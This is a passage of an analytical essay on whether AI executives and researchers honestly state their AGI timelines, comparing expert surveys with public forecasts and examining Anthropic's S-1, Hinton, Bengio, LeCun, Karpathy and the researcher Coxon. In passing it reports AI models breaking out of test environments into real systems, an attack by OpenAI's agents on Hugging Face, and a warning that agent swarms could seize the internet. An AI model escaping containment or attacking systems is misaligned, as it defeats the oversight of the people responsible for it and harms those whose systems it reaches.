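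The predictions also differ in certainty. Clark and Musk gave probabilities, and Musk's was 100%. The others used words that readers have to interpret. Altman's "probably" implies a median before 2029, and Amodei's "almost certainly" by 2030 implies a median some way before that. Amodei's "possibly" for 2026 or 2027 is a much weaker claim.

Gizmodo reports that the panel gave rapid progress by the end of the decade a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. An expert who gives it 23% could truthfully tell a reporter "possibly by 2030" but not "almost certainly", so she does disagree with Amodei about how likely an early date is. "The average expert disagrees" makes it sound as though the experts had ruled out an early date.

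The article also compares executives, whom it quotes by name and with dates, with sceptical panellists it leaves unnamed. One panellist says only that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. The article names two famous academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but as signatories of a call to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions are met, which doesn't indicate their median AGI timelines. Coverage of this kind seldom includes forecasts from named academics to compare with the anonymous ones.

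Some industry leaders are sceptical in public, despite any pressure on executives to sound optimistic. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. But a person can find a goal absurd and still expect somebody to reach it. Neither remark includes a year, so a list of dated predictions would leave both out, which is the recording problem that AI Impacts described in 2015.

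A wrong prediction does not show that the forecaster was insincere, and sincere survey answers can be badly wrong. In 2022 the institute's experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system did it in July 2025. Musk's first deadline passed at the end of 2025, and the panel surveyed four months later still put AGI decades away.

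### Whether Amodei's dates have moved

One critic wrote in 2025 that Amodei had said in 2023 that something very like AGI was two or three years away, and was still saying two or three years twenty months later. The critic compared this to Musk, who has said nearly every year since 2015 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year.

A defender replied that Amodei's 2023 statement was about a model that could pass for an educated person in conversation, while his 2025 statement was about systems that do original scientific research. The critic answered that a "generally well educated human" and a "highly intelligent" person sound much the same.

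The defender's argument is stronger. Amodei began his 2023 answer by saying it depended on the threshold, then named an easy one. Even on the critic's reading, his date moved back one year over eighteen months, from 2025 or 2026 to 2026 or 2027.

A forecaster can also be sincere when her predicted date stays the same distance away. Suppose she thinks AGI has about a 21% chance of arriving in any given year, which gives it a 50% chance within three years. If eighteen months pass without it, she can honestly say "three years" again, and by her own estimate there was a 71% chance that this would happen. A long string of misses is much harder to excuse. If each of Musk's forecasts meant only a 50% chance within a year, the probability of ten misses in a row would be about one in a thousand. A sincere person should have concluded long before the tenth that his method was wrong, though many sincere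 people don't.

Amodei's dates have hardly moved since early 2025. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that he warned in September 2026 that AI could, in six to twelve months, be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet. That puts the date between March and September 2027, inside the window he gave at Davos in January 2025. The milestone is again different, and "could" makes the warning less than a firm prediction. Consistent dates are also weak evidence of his real views, because journalists keep his old quotations and he has reason to match them. A better check would be what his company says when a wrong statement could cost it money.

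### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, is the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, but usually not over a remark at Davos.

The risk warnings that made the news describe what could happen, but not when. Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) that Anthropic warns its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Her article mentions no year for AGI. Nolan, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), quotes the company as saying that its models already write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. The company can support that claim about the present with records, but a date for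 AGI would be much harder to defend in court.

The lack of a date in these warnings is little evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because a careful lawyer would advise against naming a year whether the chief executive privately expected AGI in 2027 or in 2060. The warnings aren't forecasts either. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic is also cautious about its hopes. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes its statement that it "cannot assure you" that it will achieve its purpose of benefiting humanity.

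Anthropic's plans are more informative. By the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems build their own successors, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't get there. If the company's leaders privately thought this was decades off, telling investors that its survival depended on it would be a strange risk.

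Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $500 billion on computing according to the Los Angeles Times, $750 billion according to Mills, and about $800 billion according to Mowshowitz. Some of the agreements run for ten years. Spending is better evidence of belief than public statements, but these commitments are almost as consistent with expecting much more demand for today's kind of AI as with expecting AGI by 2028.

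Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger of AI and the costs Anthropic is willing to bear for safety, because the company wants to sound as normal as possible. Mills calls it unusually candid. Both can be right, since she compares it with other companies' filings and he compares it with what Anthropic says elsewhere. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic changes how it describes AI's danger to suit its audience, but not its AGI timelines.

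A similar difference appears between Anthropic and its co-founder Clark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a timeline of the company's work that dates the stage called "closing the loop" only as "20XX?". A month earlier, Clark had told Axios that a model would more likely than not fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which is much the same milestone. Both statements could be sincere, because Clark was giving his own estimate, while an official essay has to suit colleagues who may disagree with him.

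The offering will also reduce public statements for a while. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions, citing the quiet-period rules that restrict what companies say around a share sale. A count of public statements by company leaders in late 2026 may include fewer from Anthropic for reasons unrelated to what its leaders expect.

### Dividing up the gap

Company leaders' predicted dates cluster around 2030, about 17 years before the 2047 median for HLMI in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. There is at least some evidence about how much each possible cause contributes to this gap, except for the definition of AGI.

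| Cause | Closest available measurement | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the survey | HLMI median in 2023 (2047) against December 2024 (2042) | 5 |
| Wording | Combined 2023 median (2047) against respondents asked to name years (2040) | 7 |
| Definition | No survey has compared HLMI with a company's definition of AGI | Unknown |
| Who speaks | AI safety specialists (2033) against the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (2050) | Up to 17 |
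| Misstatement | Braghieri's effect on students, converted into years | 1 to 4 |

Mismatched dates are the easiest problem to fix in these comparisons, but writers still use old surveys. The critic compared Amodei's 2025 statements with a median of 2081 from superforecasters who answered in 2022, before ChatGPT. The critic also cited the 2116 median, which is for full automation of labour, so the definitions differ too.

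Using the December 2024 survey brings the median to 2042. Reporters usually ask executives for a year, so the fairer comparison is with respondents who also had to name years. If asking for a year still produces answers seven years earlier than the combined figure, the median drops to about 2035. Five years of the original 17-year gap would then be left to explain by differences in definition, differences in who speaks publicly, and misstatement. Company definitions often leave out physical work, which HLMI includes, and the people who run AI companies chose that career partly because they thought AGI was feasible.

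Using 2030 as the leaders' median understates the gap if anything, because several of their statements imply medians nearer 2028. The gap also depends on which survey is used for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring of 2026 and gave a median of 2050, 20 years later than 2030, so the age of the survey doesn't explain the difference. The panel's wider membership and unusual question may explain some of it, though nobody has measured how much.

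Adding up the causes doesn't work either, because they overlap. The safety specialists and the panel were different people, and they also answered differently worded questions about different definitions. Even without the definition, the largest figures for each cause add up to 33 years, almost twice the gap. Misstatement is whatever remains after the other causes are subtracted, and with overlaps this large the remainder could be five years, zero or negative. A negative remainder would mean that company leaders were giving later dates than they believed.

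### How honest answers can differ by twenty years

Selection alone can produce a large gap between public predictions and survey answers. Suppose 100 researchers agree on what AGI means, and 20 expect it in 2030 and 80 in 2050. Half of the first group and 5% of the second speak publicly, and all of them are honest. Then 10 of the 14 public predictions are for 2030, although only 20 of the 100 researchers expect AGI that year.

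The public then hears from 14 people. Ten say 2030 and four say 2050, so the median public prediction is 2030. If all 100 answer an anonymous survey, the median is 2050. The averages are closer, at about 2036 for the public predictions and 2046 for the survey.

A smaller difference in willingness to speak would also produce a public median of 2030. The early group is a quarter the size of the late one, so its members need only be more than four times as likely to speak. Sloppy record-keeping makes the distortion worse. If the four late speakers had said "not before 2040" and a compiler had kept only predictions that AGI would arrive by some year, the record would contain only the ten early speakers and show no disagreement.

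Fear of ridicule could also exist in this community without affecting either median. Perhaps the ten silent members of the early group are academics who worry about what their department would think. If they gave their dates publicly, 20 people would say 2030 and four would say 2050, and the public median would still be 2030. So an early public median is not evidence that academics feel free to give early dates.

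Another community of 100 researchers could hold the same private views but all speak publicly, with 40 of the 80 who expect AGI in 2050 saying 2030 to please an employer. Sixty people would then say 2030, so the public median would again be 2030 and the survey median 2050. Only the speakers' private answers would distinguish the two communities. All 14 speakers in the first would repeat the year they gave in public, while 40 in the second would give a year twenty years later.

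## People whose statements changed with their job or audience

Researchers can't match an anonymous survey answer to a newspaper quotation, so the most direct evidence of a misstated timeline would be a named person giving two audiences different dates for the same milestone at about the same time. Few of the commonly cited cases meet those conditions. Several are about how dangerous AI is or which method will work, and in most of them the speaker gave one date or none.

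### Hinton left Google and Bengio stayed put

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He seemed to be admitting that he had been censoring himself.

Hinton had already discussed his timeline publicly before he left Google, though. In a CBS interview broadcast in March 2023, he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less. He also declined to rule out that AI could wipe out humanity. A few days after his resignation became public, he wrote on Twitter that he predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The upper end of his range was the same before and after he left, and the big change in his view came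 while he was still at Google.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award with Hinton, shortened his timeline about as much as Hinton did while keeping his job as a professor in Montreal. In July 2023 he told a US Senate hearing that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. Both men had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear over the preceding months, so the new systems explain Hinton's new dates at least as well as his new freedom does. But Yann LeCun, the third winner of the award, saw the same systems and concluded that they were not a route to human-level intelligence.

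Bengio is also a counterexample to the claim that academics hide short timelines, since he gave his to legislators under his own name. But he was one of the most cited scientists in the world and had little to fear from his department, whereas a doctoral student with the same view might have kept quiet.

Hinton's interviews also show that people remember their own earlier timelines imprecisely. He told CBS that his earlier estimate was 20 to 50 years, and about five weeks later he told the *New York Times* that it was 30 to 50 years or even longer. He had no obvious reason to distort either figure. When people recall an earlier timeline after changing their minds, an error of ten years is not surprising.

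### Six weeks in Jacob Coxon's career

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under his own name by 28 July 2026, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir made that day. He resigned on 8 September and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

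The letter was much milder and didn't accuse anyone of acting irresponsibly. Coxon didn't write it, and people who sign a joint statement accept its wording as a compromise, so the difference between the two texts is weak evidence that he had held back until he was free to speak.

There was also new evidence. Two days after the letter appeared, Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken out of test environments into real computer systems. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" two days before Coxon quit. CTech quotes him as saying that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable. But that attack was already public when he signed the letter, so it can't fully explain the change of tone.

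Neither text contains Coxon's timeline. In his strongest sentence, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dana, who gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2029, could agree that this "could" happen. Coxon's median may well be much earlier than hers, but he didn't give one.

His claim about his colleagues is more relevant to misstatement. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear privately. He worked at both companies, and his account contradicts the usual suspicion that company staff exaggerate. If people who are afraid also tend to expect AGI soon, it supports the fourth claim, that staff play down short timelines.

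Coxon's account is still hearsay, and he names nobody. He also describes fear, which depends on how badly people expect things to go as well as when they expect AGI. Colleagues may also sound more worried than usual when talking to someone as worried as Coxon.

Insiders who describe AI as overwhelmingly powerful are also advertising their companies' product, which is one reason to doubt them. Coxon anticipated this. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares there would have begun to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to promote the company. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he's right.

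Some of his former colleagues said similar things without resigning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. So senior people at these two companies can state alarming views and keep their jobs.

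Hubinger's figure is not far from what other researchers say anonymously. Fortune (2026) notes that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical respondent put the risk of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more worried than the typical respondent, but he is not hiding a view that other researchers would find unthinkable.

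Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter by name, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the people he knows are all sincere. He suspects that outsiders look for ulterior motives partly because they would find that sincerity disturbing. Like Coxon's, his evidence is one insider vouching for others, and it has the same limits. Both accounts describe the alarm as real and differ only over whether people voice all of it.

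Researchers at Anthropic can express alarm fairly safely, since the chief executive does so himself. It would probably be riskier for a current researcher there to say that AGI was thirty years away and the company's spending plans were a mistake. Coxon told Axios that staff sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and that this can help to justify pushing ahead. This suggests that they might have little patience with a colleague who doubted that those rivals were making progress.

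### What a departing employee could lose

Until 2024, OpenAI restricted former employees from criticising it. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose vested shares, which were pay they had already earned.

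Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to. Within a week, the company told former employees it wouldn't cancel their shares and released them from the promise not to disparage it, unless the promise was mutual.

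Under the old terms, Coxon could have lost his OpenAI shares for saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

The old terms probably distorted public timelines less than they distorted public criticism, because "I expect AGI in 2030" disparages nobody. But they made late dates riskier to state than early ones. A former engineer who agreed with OpenAI's public dates could repeat them safely. One who thought the dates were hype would have had trouble saying so without criticising the company, and could have lost a great deal of money for it. If the terms affected former staff's published forecasts, they reduced the number of late ones, which would have skewed the public record towards early dates even if every statement in it was honest.

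Former staff must still keep confidential information secret, so someone whose timeline depends on an unreleased model can give the date but not the reasons. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids large AI developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It does not protect an engineer who tells a podcast that AGI is decades away, the kind of person the second familiar accusation is about.

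Ordinary equity has a subtler effect, since it can influence people without anyone threatening to take it away. One Anthropic employee wrote on a public forum that holding shares didn't affect their decisions much, but that an irrevocable pledge to give them all away had seemed worth considering, mainly so that at least one staff member would be visibly free of the bias. Coxon became visibly free of it by leaving two months early.

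Kokotajlo's timelines come closest to a clean comparison. In a published discussion in November 2023, while he worked at OpenAI, he gave a median of about four years, or 2027, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people were then doing remotely. He left in 2024, believing he was giving up a fortune to keep the right to criticise the company. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median for AGI was 2028. The milestones differ somewhat, and he had always been unusually willing to publish his forecasts, but the similar dates indicate that he had been stating his timeline openly while at OpenAI.

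### LeCun's decade of dissent at Meta

The best-known sceptic inside a large AI company was LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research lab from its early days and later became Meta's chief AI scientist. In a 2015 interview, IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook AI Director Yann LeCun on His Quest to Unleash Deep Learning*, he objected to the Singularity, the idea that AI will soon improve itself beyond human understanding. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that large language models (LLMs) could reason, plan, remember and understand the physical world only in a primitive way, if at all. Fridman's question had named Llama, Meta's own LLM, as an example (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

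In November 2025, Fortune reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave Meta and start a company (Smith, 2025). As he left, he told the *Financial Times* he was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including his new boss, Alexandr Wang, would like him not to tell the world that "LLMs basically are a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He said that his integrity as a scientist wouldn't allow him to stop saying so, and that staying had become "politically difficult". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview.

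LeCun says colleagues wished he would keep quiet, but he doesn't describe an order to do so or say that he misstated his views. He expressed the same opinion at Meta in 2024 and on his way out. Olson (2025) argued in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather* that a scientist who thinks the industry is pursuing the wrong breakthrough won't last long at a company desperate to catch up. LeCun stayed for twelve years, although for most of that time LLMs mattered much less to Meta than they did by 2025.

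His case is worrying mainly for what it implies about people with less standing. He could ignore pressure because he had a Turing Award, a professorship in New York and investors willing to fund him. An engineer on the Llama team who reached the same conclusion would have had none of these, and would have worked for a manager who believed in LLMs. If the wish LeCun describes was real, it would have had the most effect on employees whom newspapers don't interview.

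But LeCun seems to think the believers are sincere. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he said that people who think scaling LLMs leads to superintelligence "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He blames companies that hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks until nobody can risk deviating. Some of that is reputational pressure, but "hypnotized" people believe what they say. If LeCun is right, an anonymous poll of Meta's LLM researchers would find the same optimism they express in public.

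His account of leaving became milder over time. In Paris he emphasised that the company had pulled his lab into short-term work and talked of restricting publications, and he said he had good relations with Mark Zuckerberg. Both accounts can be true. People often cool down after leaving a job, and they may speak more kindly about a former employer they expect to deal with again. An account of pressure given in the week of a resignation should therefore be weighed differently from one given half a year later, though it isn't obvious which is more accurate.

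LeCun's new job also gives him a financial interest in his doubts about LLMs, because his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is building an alternative. Those doubts used to make his life difficult. They also don't clearly imply a long AGI timeline. He expects early versions of the company's systems within a year and full-scale ones a few years later. He did mock the idea of a "country of geniuses in a data center next year", Amodei's phrase, but someone can reject both LLMs as a route to AGI and a 2027 arrival date and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

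### Karpathy and the house party

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early leader at OpenAI and later Tesla's head of AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He then wrote in a post that his timelines were 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than "what you'll find in your neighborhood SF AI house party". Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch quotes the post with approval as a middle position.

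If Karpathy's ten-year timeline is 5 to 10 times as long as the party guests' timeline, the guests expect AGI in one to two years, by late 2026 or 2027. He was probably joking, and the number was rough. But the remark describes a social circle where people usually expect AGI sooner than most company leaders tell reporters, and a guest who expected it in 2045 might avoid the subject.

Investors reacted to Karpathy's ten-year forecast as if it were very pessimistic. Fortune (2025) reports that one chief executive wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would, and that a podcast host said the tech community was "experiencing whiplash". Ten years from October 2025 is 2035, seven years before the median date for HLMI in the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The definitions differ, but the forecast would have put Karpathy on the optimistic side of the researchers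 who answered anonymously.

Definitions also account for some of the surprise. People in the industry were calling 2025 "the year of agents", but Karpathy said it would be more like a decade. The software developer Simon Willison had just accepted that 2025 was the year of agents. When he heard Karpathy, he realised that Karpathy meant something more demanding by an agent, something like an employee or intern one would hire (Willison 2025). Two people could therefore agree on what a coding tool could do and still disagree about whether agents had arrived.

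Karpathy's remark compares his views with those of the people around him, so it doesn't show that he or they misstated anything. By then he ran his own education start-up and didn't depend on a company that was promising AGI. That may have made it easier for him to speak openly. It may also have let him think differently, since he no longer worked among people with shorter timelines.

### What leaders tell staff and funders

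On 2 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta employees at an internal meeting that the development of AI agents over at least the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". A year earlier he had written publicly that superintelligence was in sight. Reuters heard a recording of the 2026 remarks, and The Jerusalem Post republished its article as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*.

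Zuckerberg's two statements are about different things, although they fit the contrast that critics of the industry expect between confidence in public and doubt in front of staff. Someone can think that superintelligence is coming and still be disappointed by four months of progress on tools that book travel or write code. Zuckerberg said that executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code when Meta planned its restructuring in January and February, and that the following months disappointed them. This new evidence explains his change of mind, even without the change of audience.

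The audience was not neutral either. Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce in May and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams, and the meeting was partly about how badly this had gone. It was easier for him to blame the pace of the technology than the plan. He was also talking to thousands of people, one of whom evidently recorded him, and an experienced chief executive has to expect that. In the same speech he predicted bigger benefits from Meta's AI investments within three to six months. It would be useful to compare the speech with what he told investors about agents that summer, since they were also waiting for a return on the $145 billion that Meta might spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

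In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give a real chance of producing AGI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which points to somewhere between 2023 and 2025. The message came to light through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it had said publicly only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

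The private estimate was therefore earlier and far more definite than the public one, as one would expect if company staff played down short timelines. But Musk was one of OpenAI's main funders, and its founders were about to need much more money, so the email may have been meant to win his support as well as to share a sincere estimate. Sutskever also predicted in it that AI would completely solve robotics within three years, which suggests either salesmanship or great optimism, and the text doesn't show which. His colleagues were less optimistic, if the staff votes that Karen Hao described are a guide.

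Companies also address different audiences through different people. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules for AI, wrote on X that tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI's executives were publicly asking for restraint at the time. Bores's example is about policy, so in Kuran's terms the company may be misreporting a preference. It isn't evidence of when anyone at OpenAI expects AGI.

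### Why three cases can mean 5% or 50%

One well-documented case would show that AI researchers sometimes shade their views. It couldn't show how many do, because the number of cases that become public depends on much more than how many people are hiding something.

Two companies can produce the same number of public confessions even if staff at one are far more likely to misstate their AGI timelines. Suppose each has 2,000 staff, and 100 people (5%) at the first and 1,000 (50%) at the second give reporters and colleagues a date they don't believe. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, 10 of these people leave the first company and 100 leave the second. The first company treats its former staff generously, and 30% of the 10 later tell a journalist what they really thought. The second makes them sign strict agreements, and only 3% of the 100 do. Each company therefore produces three public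 confessions a year, and a newspaper reader would judge them equally honest.

The famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often people's statements change with their job or audience. Coxon's resignation drew an enormous audience because he said that AI might kill everyone. A colleague who left the same week because she thought AGI was a long way off and wanted a quieter job would have had no reason to announce it. Reporters seek out Hinton and LeCun because they are eminent, and their eminence also meant they risked little by speaking. Kokotajlo's stated timeline was the same before and after he left, and that consistency gets much less attention than his resignation because it isn't news.

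A fairer count would start from a list of everyone who left the large AI companies in a given year, whether or not they made the news, and look for dated forecasts each person made in the year before and the year after leaving. Bengio's example is a reason to add a comparison group of people who stayed in their jobs, to account for new evidence that changed everyone's forecasts. However, most people on the list would have published no date in either year. They might have stayed silent because of fear or contracts, or because they never had a date in mind, and only they could say which.
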